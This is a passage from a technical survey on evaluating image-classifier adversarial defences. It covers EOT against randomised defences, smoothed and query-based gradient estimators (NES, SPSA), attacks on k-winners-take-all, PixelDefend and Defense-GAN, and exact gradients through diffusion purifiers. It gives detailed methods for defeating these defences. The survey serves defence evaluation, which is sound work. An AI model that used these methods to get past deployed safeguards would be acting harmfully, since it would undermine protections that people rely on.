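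The other change was to the order of the transformations. The defence picks a new selection and order for every copy, but the attack used one selection and order for all copies within a step and changed it between steps. This change alone took plain EOT from 70.8% to 51.4%. The variance of the gradient signs fell only from 0.97 to 0.94, but a quantity that is always $+1$ or $-1$ has a variance of 1 minus its squared mean, so the squared mean doubled from 0.03 to 0.06. Some of that agreement between signs is specific to one order, and the attack relies on later steps to average it out. Every attack except the baseline used this change, so some of the improvement over plain EOT that is attributed to the new losses comes from the change in ordering.

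Finally, the attack used momentum, which moves the image along a running average of past gradients, so earlier draws keep contributing to later steps without extra computation. The best averaging length varied between settings, so Sitawarin and colleagues used aggregated momentum, which combines six running averages of different lengths. Accuracy was 51% with the new loss and the skip-connection change but no momentum, 23% with aggregated momentum but the old loss, and 6% with all the changes together. The attack needed more than a thousand steps for accuracy to level off.

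AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, did much worse than plain EOT because it was designed for deterministic models. Its attacks usually stop working on an image after the first misclassification. On a randomised model, that misclassification may be due to chance, so the attack can stop before finding an image that reliably fools the defence. Even when Sitawarin and colleagues counted every such misclassification as a success, accuracy was 77.3%. AutoAttack's mode for randomised models, with 20 draws, left accuracy at 88.6% under the normal scoring, almost the same as with no attack.

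### Defences with too little randomness to need EOT

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), asked whether attackers had needed EOT. They first tested a defence that rotates each image by a random angle between −90 and 90 degrees, and gave every attack 50 gradient computations per image. PGD fooled the classifier on every image, both with 50 steps and one draw per step and with ten steps and five draws per step. Targeted attacks succeeded on 99% of images in both settings.

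They then reran earlier EOT attacks on published defences with a single draw per step, otherwise changing only settings such as the number and size of steps.

| Defence | With EOT | With one draw per step |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues | 100% success, 30,000 gradients | 99.0%, 1,000 gradients |
| Random resizing and padding | 100%, 30,000 gradients | 100%, 200 gradients |
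| Stochastic activation pruning | 100%, 5,000 gradients | 100%, 500 gradients |

On two other defences, the single-draw attacks succeeded on 98.4% and 96.1% of images. Gao and colleagues explain that an iterative attack already averages gradients over its steps, particularly when the step size is small. This agrees with the single-pixel calculation. They had cut the step size to a hundredth in their attacks against the input transformations.

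Gao and colleagues may have tested a weakened copy of activation pruning, which Dhillon and Carlini later corrected, because they used the official code of the earlier attacks. Even ten draws per step were not enough against the correct defence, so activation pruning isn't a safe example of a defence with too little randomness.

EOT did help when the randomness was large. Gao and colleagues attacked randomised smoothing, which adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image and takes a majority vote. The noise level was 0.5 on pixel values from 0 to 1, and each attack used 1,000 gradients per image. Taking 100 steps with ten draws each succeeded on 40.3% of targeted attempts, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one draw each. They say their results do not invalidate EOT, but they advise tuning the standard attack first, because using EOT by default can hide how weak a defence is.

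Their other argument concerns what randomness can achieve at all. A network usually loses accuracy when a defence transforms its inputs at random, so developers train it further on transformed images. If training made the network perfectly invariant, giving the same label for every draw, the defence would have no effect on either clean or adversarial images. Gao and colleagues prove a version of this for a toy problem. The input is a single number drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean $+1$ or $-1$, depending on its label, and the classifier outputs its sign. The defence adds noise with mean 1 and variance $\sigma^2$. Their formulas give the following results for $\sigma = 1$ and a budget of 0.5:

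| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of correct inputs that survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, threshold refitted | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, refitted, majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the last column, which rises when the defence adds noise and falls again as training and voting restore invariance. Accuracy under attack is never higher with the defence than without it. Robustness appears to improve because the noise makes the classifier fail on vulnerable inputs before any attack begins, so those inputs are not counted.

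The theorem covers only this setting, but experiments on real networks gave similar results. Gao and colleagues tested versions of BaRT with up to six transformations on Imagenette. Training on the transformed images raised clean accuracy above 90% and the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

Lucas and colleagues tested how much randomness helps three defences by fixing each one's random seed, so that it used the same noise for every prediction, and attacking both the fixed and random versions with PGD. Randomised smoothing was about equally robust either way once it averaged predictions over five or more noisy copies of the input, and a defence based on an energy model behaved almost identically. DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and removes it with a diffusion model, kept 67% accuracy with one fixed noise pattern, 83% when it alternated between two, and 88% with new noise for each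 prediction.

They conclude that most of DiffPure's robustness comes from the denoising. But the jump from 67% to 83% may reflect a weak attack. An attacker who knows there are only two patterns can compute the exact average of their gradients, so the second pattern should not add much real protection.

### EOT inside AutoAttack

Two recent studies of AutoAttack touch on EOT, but neither tests it against a randomised defence. *Less Is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) switched parts of AutoAttack on and off for four CIFAR-10 networks. On three adversarially trained networks, EOT typically changed the success rate by 0.1 percentage points or less. On the fourth, which relies on obfuscated gradients, EOT raised the first attack's success rate from 64.3% to 65.3% but made no consistent difference to the full set of attacks. The paper concludes that EOT's benefit is marginal.

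All four networks are deterministic, so averaging could not help. Turning EOT on also barely changed the attack that Melis and colleagues ran. On the first network, the average number of forward and backward passes per image rose from 196 to 197, whereas averaging even two draws at every step would have roughly doubled it. With EOT off, their version starts from a gradient of zero instead of computing one before the first step, so the experiment measures the effect of computing one initial gradient.

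*Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (Al-Najjar and Jelasity, 2026) describes EOT in similar terms, as a loop that APGD runs once before its main iterations. The paper varies the loss in that initial phase, not the number of draws. Starting with cross-entropy and then switching to a loss based on ratios of logit differences lowered one CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy from 68.2% to 67.7% with almost no extra computation. This improvement is useful for deterministic models but isn't relevant to averaging.

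If a tool averages gradients only before its main loop, its first step against a randomised defence will be accurate, but all later steps will be noisy. An evaluator can check for this by counting gradient computations, which should total about 1,000 for 100 steps with ten draws each.

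## Smoothing a discontinuous loss and estimating gradients from outputs

EOT averages the loss over the randomness in a defence. A deterministic model has no randomness, but its loss can still be flat between jumps, or so jagged that a gradient describes only a tiny neighbourhood. The attacker can then add random noise to the input and average the loss over that noise. The averaged loss is smooth even if the original is full of jumps, and the attacker can estimate its gradient without backpropagation.

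### The Gaussian-smoothed loss

Let $u$ be a vector of independent standard normal values, one for each input value, and let $s$ be the width of the noise. The smoothed loss is

$$L_s(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[L(x+su)\right] = \int L(z)\,p_s(z-x)\,dz, \qquad p_s(w) \propto e^{-\lVert w\rVert^2/(2s^2)}$$

where $z = x+su$ is the noisy point. In the integral, $x$ appears only in the bell curve $p_s$, so differentiating with respect to $x$ never touches $L$. It multiplies the bell curve by $(z-x)/s^2$, which equals $u/s$, and the gradient is therefore

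$$\nabla L_s(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[L(x+su)\,u\right]$$

To estimate the gradient of the smoothed loss, the attacker draws random directions, weights each by the loss after a step in that direction, and averages them. This is a zeroth-order estimate, meaning it uses only output values.

The formula is correct but very noisy. If the loss is 5 everywhere near $x$, the slope is zero, yet at $s = 0.001$ each draw returns 5,000 times a random vector. Since $u$ and $-u$ are equally likely, the attacker can query both and subtract:

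$$\nabla L_s(x) = \frac{1}{2s}\,\mathbb{E}_u\left[\left(L(x+su) - L(x-su)\right)u\right]$$

A constant loss now cancels within each pair.

### Averaging gradients and differencing outputs

An attacker with white-box access could instead backpropagate at each noisy point and average the gradients, much as in EOT. If the loss is continuous, even with kinks like those of a ReLU network, the two methods have the same mean. If it has jumps, they don't. For a single input value, with jumps of size $J_j$ at positions $a_j$,

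$$L_s'(x) = \mathbb{E}_u\left[L'(x+su)\right] + \sum_j \frac{J_j}{s}\,\varphi\!\left(\frac{a_j - x}{s}\right)$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. Averaging gradients estimates the first term and leaves out the jumps.

If a loss is 0 below zero and 1 above it, Gaussian smoothing with $s = 0.1$ gives it a slope of $\varphi(1)/0.1 = 2.42$ at $x = -0.1$. Averaging sampled derivatives gives zero even after a million draws, because each draw lands on one of the two flat parts. Averaging output differences over pairs of points recovers the slope. About 32% of pairs have one point on each side of the jump and contribute at least 5 each, and the average over all pairs is 2.42.

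Averaged gradients can also point the wrong way. Suppose the loss falls with a slope of −1 but jumps up by 0.02 every 0.01, so its overall slope is 1. Averaging gradients gives −1 for any number of draws, while differencing outputs with $s = 0.03$ gives almost exactly 1 on average.

When the loss has no jumps, averaging gradients works much better than estimating them from outputs, because one backward pass gives a slope for every pixel, while a pair of outputs gives a single number. Attackers who want their examples to transfer between models also average gradients from nearby points. *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient Guided* (2025) notes that independent random samples do not reliably give a stable direction, and proposes guiding the sampling.

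An evaluator can usually tell a jump from a steep slope by plotting the loss at points along a line through the input. As the points get closer together, the change in loss between neighbouring points shrinks for a slope but not for a jump.

### Estimators and their query counts

The most direct zeroth-order method changes one input value at a time. For each of the $D$ values, it computes

$$\frac{L(x+\eta e_i) - L(x-\eta e_i)}{2\eta}$$

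where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. One gradient takes $2D$ queries. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, put this at 536,406 queries for a colour image of 299 by 299 pixels. *Practical Black-box Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* reduces the number by changing random groups of pixels together, or by searching only along the main directions in which the data vary.

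Ilyas and colleagues used natural evolution strategies (NES), a method that maximises the average of an objective over a cloud of random points. With a Gaussian cloud, it becomes the paired formula above. Each iteration of the attack runs as follows:

1. Draw $n$ random directions $u_1, \dots, u_n$.
2. Query the model at $x^t + su_i$ and $x^t - su_i$ for each direction.
3. Multiply each difference in the objective by its $u_i$, average the results and divide by $2s$.
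4. Take a PGD step using the signs of this estimate.

They attacked Inception v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target label for each, a perturbation budget of 0.05, and $s = 0.001$. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, about 2% of the number needed to estimate a single gradient coordinate by coordinate.

Simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA) is nearly the same algorithm as NES. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, used it in an attack that draws each entry of the direction as $+1$ or $-1$, so every query moves every pixel by exactly $s$. SPSA divides by the entries of the direction and NES multiplies by them, but the result is the same when every entry is $+1$ or $-1$. Uesato and colleagues also tried NES and a coordinate-wise method, and consider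 the choice between them relatively unimportant.

As *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, points out, SPSA needs only two queries for an estimate, whatever the dimension. The estimate gets worse as the dimension grows, though. For a linear loss, it's possible to calculate the squared error exactly, relative to the squared length of the gradient:

| Method | Queries | Relative squared error |
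|---|---|---|
| Coordinate by coordinate | $2D$ | 0 |
| NES with $n$ pairs | $2n$ | $(D+1)/n$ |
| SPSA with $n$ pairs | $2n$ | $(D-1)/n$ |

With $2D$ queries, the random methods have a relative error of about 1, whereas the coordinate-wise method is exact. However, the random methods let the attacker take a step after far fewer queries. The same tradeoff arises in EOT, where many rough steps often work better than a few accurate ones.

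The gradient estimates behind each step can be very rough. Ilyas and colleagues used 50 samples per estimate, or 25 mirrored pairs, for an image with 268,203 values. On a linear loss, the cosine of the angle between such an estimate and the true gradient would be about 0.01, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The attack still succeeded because an undefended network is extremely sensitive and because momentum let the attack accumulate information over hundreds of steps. *QEBA* (2020), which estimates gradients from labels alone, finds similar scaling, with the expected cosine growing as the square root of the ratio of sampled directions to dimensions.

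A white-box attacker can often reduce the number of dimensions by estimating gradients only for the step that blocks backpropagation. If a defence rounds the ten logits of a CIFAR-10 classifier, the attacker can vary those logits directly and estimate the gradient with 20 evaluations of the rounding step, without rerunning the network. The attacker then uses exact backpropagation through the network to turn this estimate into a gradient with respect to the pixels.

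### Choosing the width of the noise

For the unit step seen from a distance of 0.1, the smoothed slope depends on the noise width like this:

| Noise width $s$ | Smoothed slope | Draws that cross the jump |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.00007 | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 0.05 | 1.08 | 2.3% |
| 0.1 | 2.42 | 15.9% |
| 0.3 | 1.26 | 36.9% |
| 1.0 | 0.40 | 46.0% |

The slope of the smoothed loss is largest when the noise is as wide as the distance to the jump, and it shrinks quickly as the noise gets narrower. At a noise width of 0.02, the slope is still nonzero, but an estimate from a realistic number of draws would be zero every time.

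Rounded outputs have the same effect. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes an undefended network whose final logits are rounded extremely finely. Backpropagation gives a zero gradient or none at all, but finite differences still work.

Gradient estimates from outputs work only if the queries are far enough apart. Suppose the loss changes in steps of 0.01 and its underlying gradient has length 1. With $s = 0.001$, a move in a random direction typically changes the underlying loss by 0.001, so both queries in a pair return the same value unless $x$ is near a jump. With $s = 0.03$, the two losses typically differ by 0.06, or six steps. The coordinate-wise method fails even with moves of 0.03. In an image with 150,528 values, the underlying loss has a typical slope of about 0.0026 along each coordinate, so moving one value by 0.03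 each way changes the loss by only about 0.00015.

If the noise is too wide, the smoothed gradient can point away from a peak that the attacker could reach. Suppose the loss is 1 between 0.02 and 0.03, 0.5 everywhere below −0.2, and 0 elsewhere. An attacker who starts at 0 with a budget of 0.05 can reach the narrow peak but not the broad region on the left. With $s = 0.02$, the slope of the smoothed loss at 0 is +5.6, towards the peak. With $s = 0.2$, it is −0.59, towards the region the attacker cannot reach.

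An attacker who follows these estimates is maximising the smoothed loss, whose maximum may be at a different point from that of the original loss. Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, make the same point about training: evolution strategies optimise the average over the noise, not the objective at its centre. The attacker therefore has to test each iterate on the real model without noise, and should try several smoothing widths. A reasonable range is from about a thirtieth of the perturbation budget to the whole of it. At $s = \epsilon$, the noise is about as long as the largest allowed perturbation and changes about a third of the pixels by more than the budget.

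### SPSA against defended models

Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA against JPEG compression on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255. It reduced accuracy to 0%, compared with 15% on adversarial images made against the undefended network. They also used SPSA to attack PixelDefend, whose long reconstruction loop makes gradients vanish. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, PixelDefend's accuracy was 75% under a transferred one-step attack and about 10% under SPSA.

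In both cases SPSA queried the whole defence, so Uesato and colleagues did not have to design a substitute for any component. However, they describe gradient-free optimisers as orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones, and warn that an attack on PixelDefend that used more computation might find further adversarial examples. For JPEG, the straight-through estimator needs one backward pass while SPSA needs many queries, so SPSA makes more sense as a check on a substitute than as a replacement for it.

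If the gradient is good, SPSA should do slightly worse than PGD. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, Uesato and colleagues measured 51% accuracy under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) ran the same check on a network trained with extra unlabelled images. Accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA, with 40 iterations and a batch size of 8,192, and 61.1% under PGD. The paper also compared the final losses image by image and found that the two attacks reliably reached similar values. This is better evidence than the average accuracies because it shows that SPSA was working.

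The same check would suit the spiking networks in *MPD-SGR*, because both of that paper's attacks relied on the same surrogate gradients, which SPSA doesn't use. Its random perturbations would need to be large enough to change some of the spikes.

### k-winners-take-all

The best-known test of smoothing concerns a defence designed to destroy gradients. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) replaces the ReLU in each layer with a function that keeps the $k$ largest activations and sets the rest to zero. The value of $k$ is a fixed share of the layer's size, 10% in the most robust versions.

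The jumps occur when a small change in the input changes which activations a layer keeps. Suppose a layer produces the activations 0.50 and 0.49, keeps only the larger, and passes the result to a unit with weights 3 and −3. The output is $3 \times 0.50 = 1.5$. If the attacker raises the second activation by 0.02, the layer keeps that one instead, and the output drops to $-3 \times 0.51 = -1.53$. Backpropagation at the starting point gives the second activation a slope of zero because the layer discarded it. In a deep network, a change in which activations one layer keeps can change which ones all the later layers keep.

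Between jumps the network is linear, so a gradient exists almost everywhere, but each one is valid only within a tiny region. Xiao and colleagues argue that the jumps are dense as the input varies but sparse as the weights vary, which would explain why the networks still train normally. They knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use for BPDA, and expected the errors of any such approximation to accumulate from layer to layer.

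Xiao and colleagues tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with several gradient attacks and with examples transferred from another network. The transferred examples did worse than the gradient attacks, so the usual warning sign, black-box attacks beating white-box ones, was absent. But Tramèr and colleagues point out that transfer attacks are often weak, and even the best typically succeed less than half the time. Xiao and colleagues had not tried any attack that queries the defended model directly.

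Tramèr and colleagues began with ordinary PGD, using 400 steps rather than the original maximum of 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples by chance. They then plotted the loss along a random direction, changing the input by at most 0.1%. The loss stayed roughly constant, jumped to a new value, and stayed constant again. Their final attack averaged over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps, with a noise width equal to the full perturbation budget of 8/255.

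| CIFAR-10 network | Lowest accuracy found by Xiao and colleagues | Accuracy after smoothing |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, ordinary training | 0.0% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, ordinary training | 13.1% | 0% |
| ReLU, adversarial training | 43.6% | – |
| k-winners-take-all, adversarial training | 50.7% | 0.16% |

The most damaging results are in the last two rows, where the activation function removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally provides. As with thermometer encoding, the cause was training against a weak attack.

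Which kind of averaging broke the defence is less clear, because Tramèr and colleagues describe the attack in two ways. Their text proposes to query the model and estimate gradients from finite differences over a larger region. But the formula they print averages backpropagated gradients:

$$g(x) = \frac{2}{\sigma M}\sum_{j=0}^{M/2}\left[\nabla_x L(f(x+\delta),y) + \nabla_x L(f(x-\delta),y)\right]$$

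Here $M$ is the number of perturbations, $\sigma$ is the noise width and $\delta$ is a fresh draw of noise for each term. This average would leave out the jumps in the loss, which the defence relies on. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reads the formula literally, classifying the attack as white-box gradient averaging and the query-based attack as an untested suggestion.

However, the printed formula includes a factor of $1/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the noise width. This factor is needed when estimating a gradient from outputs, but not when averaging gradients. The formula therefore looks like a mistaken version of the paired formula, with gradients written where loss differences should be.

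The current tutorial on this attack, *Defeating Noisy Gradients* in the documentation for the attack library SecML-Torch, also uses differences between outputs. It describes its version as querying the model without computing the white-box gradient. The library's `eot_gradient` module multiplies each noise vector $u$ by the loss at $x+su$ minus the loss at $x-su$. The library's name for this method is expectation over transformation, but the model has no randomness to average over, so a reader who relied on the name might implement the wrong method.

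The tutorial attacks a k-winners-take-all ResNet-18 on five CIFAR-10 images, with 100 steps at 8/255. PGD from the Foolbox library fooled the network on none of the images, SecML-Torch's PGD on two, and the smoothed attack, with 300 samples per step and a noise width of 0.03, on four. SecML-Torch attributes its advantage over Foolbox to keeping the best point found during the attack, whereas Foolbox returns the last one.

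Five images are enough for a demonstration but too few for a measurement. The smoothed attack also used far fewer samples than the original. On a linear loss with 3,072 input values, a gradient estimate from 150 pairs would have a cosine similarity of about 0.22 with the true gradient, compared with 0.87 for 10,000 pairs. The attack may only need more samples to succeed on the surviving image. Neither Tramèr and colleagues nor the tutorial compares the two kinds of averaging on the same network, so we don't know whether averaged gradients would also have broken the defence, and an evaluator facing a jagged loss should try both.

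### Search without a gradient

If no noise width gives a useful slope, the attacker can search directly instead of estimating gradients. The Square attack, one of the four attacks in AutoAttack, picks a random square patch of the image, changes its colours by the full budget, and keeps the change if it makes the loss worse for the model. It uses the model's scores but not its gradients, so a zero gradient doesn't stop it.

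Decision-based attacks use only the predicted label. The Boundary Attack by Wieland Brendel and colleagues starts from an image that the model already gets wrong, then alternates between moving along the boundary of the wrong label's region and moving towards the original image. Chen and Gu's *RayS* is another label-only attack, with no settings to tune and no dependence on a loss function. They recommend it as a check for models that only appear robust. Such an attack can reveal when a model appears robust only because the loss or the gradient is broken.

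Smoothing also makes it possible to estimate gradients when a model returns only labels. Ilyas and colleagues took an image that already had the target label, added small random noise to 50 copies, and recorded how highly the target label ranked on average. This average changes gradually even though the label changes in jumps, so they could estimate its gradient with NES while moving the image towards the original. The attack succeeded on 90% of 100 images, with a median of 2.7 million queries, more than 200 times as many as when they could see the probabilities.

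An attack that fails may have stopped too early. Tramèr and colleagues note that decision-based attacks can do as well as gradient-based ones if they run until convergence, but an attack stopped after 10,000 queries is usually far from converging. The evaluator should plot the best result so far against the number of queries and keep going while the curve is still falling.

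## Differentiating through long computations such as diffusion purification

A purification defence reconstructs the input, usually with a generative model, before classifying it. If the reconstruction contains no rounding or jumps, its derivative exists and an attacker could in principle use it directly. This is difficult because the defence passes the image through a neural network dozens or hundreds of times, and backpropagation has to go through every pass.

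Backpropagating through a long computation multiplies many Jacobians, which can make the gradient vanish or explode. Some of the vanishing is correct because the defence does erase some changes to the input. If every iteration removes a tenth of any change in one direction and leaves changes in another direction alone, the gradient should shrink in the first direction. Backpropagation also stores the activations of every pass, so 100 passes need about 100 times the memory of one.

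### PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

PixelDefend, a defence that Yang Song and colleagues proposed at ICLR 2018, uses a PixelCNN, a network that predicts each pixel from the pixels before it, to search greedily for the most probable image within a small distance of the input. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation budget of 0.031. They dismissed attacks that differentiate through the whole defence, arguing that the gradient would vanish and take too long to compute.

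Athalye and colleagues avoided differentiating through PixelDefend's loop by running PixelDefend on the forward pass and using BPDA to skip the loop on the backward pass. This reduced accuracy to 9%, close to the 10% that Uesato and colleagues reached with SPSA. PixelDefend can move each pixel only slightly, so its output stays close to its input, which helps explain why such a crude approximation was enough. Putting PixelDefend in front of an adversarially trained classifier did not make the classifier more robust.

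Defense-GAN, by Pouya Samangouei and colleagues, uses a generator $G$ that turns a short random vector $z$ into an image of a handwritten digit. To classify an input $x$, the defence uses gradient descent from several random starts to find the $z$ that minimises $\lVert G(z) - x\rVert$, then classifies $G(z)$. Samangouei and colleagues attacked the defence by backpropagating through this search. The attack fooled only 30% of inputs on the weakest model and under 5% on the strongest, even with no limit on the size of the change, and the failure of an unbounded attack is one of the five warning signs of obfuscated gradients.

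Athalye and colleagues got round the search with reparameterisation. Let $g$ be the defence, and suppose the attacker has a differentiable function $h$ with $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. If the attacker considers only inputs of the form $x' = h(z)$, then

$$f(g(x')) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

and the loop drops out of the calculation. The attacker differentiates $h$ once, no matter how many iterations $g$ takes.

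If Defense-GAN's search were perfect, it would return any image that the generator can produce unchanged, so $G$ could serve as $h$. The attack then minimises

$$\lVert G(z) - x\rVert_2^2 + c\,\ell(G(z))$$

where $\ell$ is small when the classifier gives a wrong label and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. This took under a minute per image and always succeeded. The average distortion was 0.0027, compared with 0.0019 for the undefended classifier, so even a perfect projector would have made the attacker's task only slightly harder.

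The same images did not fool the real Defense-GAN. Its search takes a limited number of steps, so it often settles on a vector other than the attacker's $z$ and produces a slightly different image. That small change can move an adversarial example back across the decision boundary. These search errors protected Defense-GAN better than its underlying principle did. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA against the real search, which succeeded on 45% of images and left 55% accuracy at a distortion of about 0.005.

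Reparameterisation requires images that the purifier leaves exactly unchanged, and diffusion purifiers have none because they add fresh noise to every input. The evaluator therefore has to differentiate through the purification loop or approximate its derivative.

### How a diffusion purifier works

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to remove noise from images. Weili Nie and colleagues turned one into a defence, DiffPure, in 2022. It first mixes the input with Gaussian noise $u$:

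$$x_{t^*} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;x + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t^*}}\;u$$

The number $t^*$ sets how much noise to add. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure uses 100 of the model's 1,000 noise levels, so $\bar\alpha_{t^*}$ is about 0.90. With pixel values rescaled to run from −1 to 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.32, roughly five times the largest change that a budget of 8/255 allows.

The purifier then goes back down through the noise levels. At each one, a network $\varepsilon_\theta$ estimates the noise in the image, and the purifier removes a little of it and adds a smaller amount of fresh noise $z_t$:

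$$x_{t-1} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1-\beta_t}}\left(x_t - \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\right) + \sigma_t z_t$$

Here $\beta_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are small fixed constants. After 100 such steps, an ordinary classifier labels $x_0$. The noise is meant to mask the attacker's perturbation, and the network is meant to rebuild a natural image with the same content.

GDMP, a guided version, also pulls the image towards the original input at every step by following the gradient of a distance between the two. This keeps more of the content, so the defence can add more noise in total. On CIFAR-10 it purifies each image four times, with 36 steps each time.

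### Four ways to differentiate the loop

BPDA with the identity takes the least compute because it skips the purifier on the backward pass. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares how several purifiers change clean images. Blurs and JPEG stay close to the identity, while diffusion purifiers make larger, structured changes, so the identity is a much worse substitute for diffusion purifiers.

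Until 2023, most papers on diffusion purifiers nevertheless treated BPDA as the strongest available attack. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, compared it with attacks that backpropagate through the purifier. All of these results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Defence | BPDA | Backpropagation through the purifier |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
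| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| ADP, an earlier purifier based on a similar model | 66.9% | 33.5% |

The full process needed too much memory, so Lee and Kim often used what they call a surrogate process. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, longer steps. The attacker replaces 100 steps with, say, ten, backpropagates through those ten, and tests the finished image on the original purifier. Unlike BPDA, this method uses the substitute on the forward pass as well as the backward pass. Doing so usually weakens an attack, but here the substitute is the same model run with larger steps, so its outputs are realistic.

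Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, which describes the purifier as a differential equation and solves a second equation backwards in time to obtain the gradient, recovering the intermediate images along the way. This needs little memory and is exact in theory, but in practice its accuracy depends on the numerical solver. Lee and Kim measured 74.4% accuracy for DiffPure under the adjoint gradient, 28 points higher than under the surrogate. For SODEF, a defence without a diffusion model, they measured 57.8% under the adjoint gradient and 49.3% under the exact one. The undefended classifier scored 53.7%, so SODEF appeared to help when attacked with the adjoint gradient and to do harm when attacked with the exact one.

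The remaining method, gradient checkpointing, gives the exact gradient by computing everything twice:

1. Run the purifier without storing activations. Save each intermediate image $x_t$ and all the random values.
2. Classify $x_0$ and backpropagate the loss as far as $x_0$. Call the result $v_0$.
3. Load $x_1$ and its noise, recompute $x_0$ from them with activations stored, and multiply $v_0$ by the transposed Jacobian of that one step. This gives $v_1$, the gradient at $x_1$. Delete the activations.
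4. Repeat for each earlier image up to $x_{t^*}$, then multiply by $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t^*}}$ to get the gradient at the input.

The saved images take almost no space. For CIFAR-10, 100 of them contain 307,200 numbers, or about 1.2 megabytes. The method requires one extra forward pass. If each recomputed image exactly equals the saved one, the attacker has replayed the forward pass correctly.

| Gradient | Memory | Error | Typical fault |
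|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The classifier's activations | Ignores everything the purifier does | Too far from the real purifier |
| Adjoint | Does not grow with the number of steps | Exact in theory, solver errors in practice | Recovered images drift from the real ones |
| Surrogate | Grows with the length of the short process | Gradient of a coarser purifier | Long steps applied to images from the fine process |
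| Checkpointing | Activations for one step, plus one image per step | None beyond rounding | Wrong times, new noise, missing guidance terms |

### Bugs in supposedly exact gradients

Several groups had already used checkpointing to attack diffusion purifiers when *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, NeurIPS 2025) reported faults in the existing implementations. The paper measured most of these faults on a single CIFAR-10 image.

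One gradient error comes from rounding. The widely used solver library torchsde converts the time variable into a tensor, which rounds slightly differently from an ordinary number. Checkpointing code that does not account for this conversion evaluates the network at slightly different time values when it recomputes the steps. With at least 30 steps, the norm of the resulting gradient error was more than 90% of the correct gradient's norm, and with 100 steps it was 100%.

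The measurement doesn't establish that the gradients are nearly orthogonal, which is how Kassis and colleagues interpret it. Two orthogonal vectors of equal length have a relative error of 141%. A relative error of 100% could come from a gradient of zero, or from one of the correct length that is 60 degrees off, which would still be an excellent attack direction in thousands of dimensions. The share of matching signs would have been more informative, since PGD uses only the signs.

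In DiffPure, an attacker who has saved the images doesn't need to reproduce the noise, because each step adds its fresh noise in a way that doesn't affect that step's derivative. Reproducing the noise does matter in guided purifiers if the guidance uses random values. Kassis and colleagues also found that the graphics software could choose different convolution routines on the two passes, but this changed the gradient by less than 0.01%.

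Guidance causes a more serious problem. In GDMP, the original input affects every step through both the guidance and the image being purified, but basic checkpointing only tracks gradients through the image. The guidance is itself a gradient, so differentiating it requires second derivatives, which automatic differentiation libraries discard by default. The relative error for GDMP exceeded $10^4$, so the incomplete gradient must be far larger in norm than the correct one.

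The effect on accuracy was much smaller. Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, which according to Kassis and colleagues omits the guidance terms, left GDMP with 24.1% accuracy, while the complete gradient left 19.5%. The incomplete gradient was evidently still useful against that defence. But if a purifier uses the input only as guidance, an attacker who omits the guidance terms has no gradient left.

Kassis and colleagues also examined the code of DiffHammer, an earlier attack. DiffHammer saves images from a process with fine steps, then computes gradients as if the steps between them were twice as long. The surrogate method avoids this error by using the long steps in both the forward and backward passes.

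The last fault is using too few draws for EOT. Kassis and colleagues computed the averaged gradient 20 times for each number of draws and compared the results. The differences between them kept shrinking up to about 64 draws, whereas most earlier work had used 10 to 20. Going from 10 draws to 64 should cut the noise by a factor of 2.5. On one A100 GPU, an attack iteration on a CIFAR-10 image took about 17 seconds with 10 draws and 53 seconds with 128. With 128 draws, running 100 iterations on each of 256 images would take up to 16 days, which explains why these evaluations use so few images.

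The paper also includes a theorem that such attacks steer the diffusion model into generating adversarial images. The proof is essentially the usual justification for EOT, which does not guarantee that an adversarial example exists within the budget. The attack leaves the network's weights fixed, although the theorem describes it as "modifying the parameters".

### Single runs, worst cases and votes

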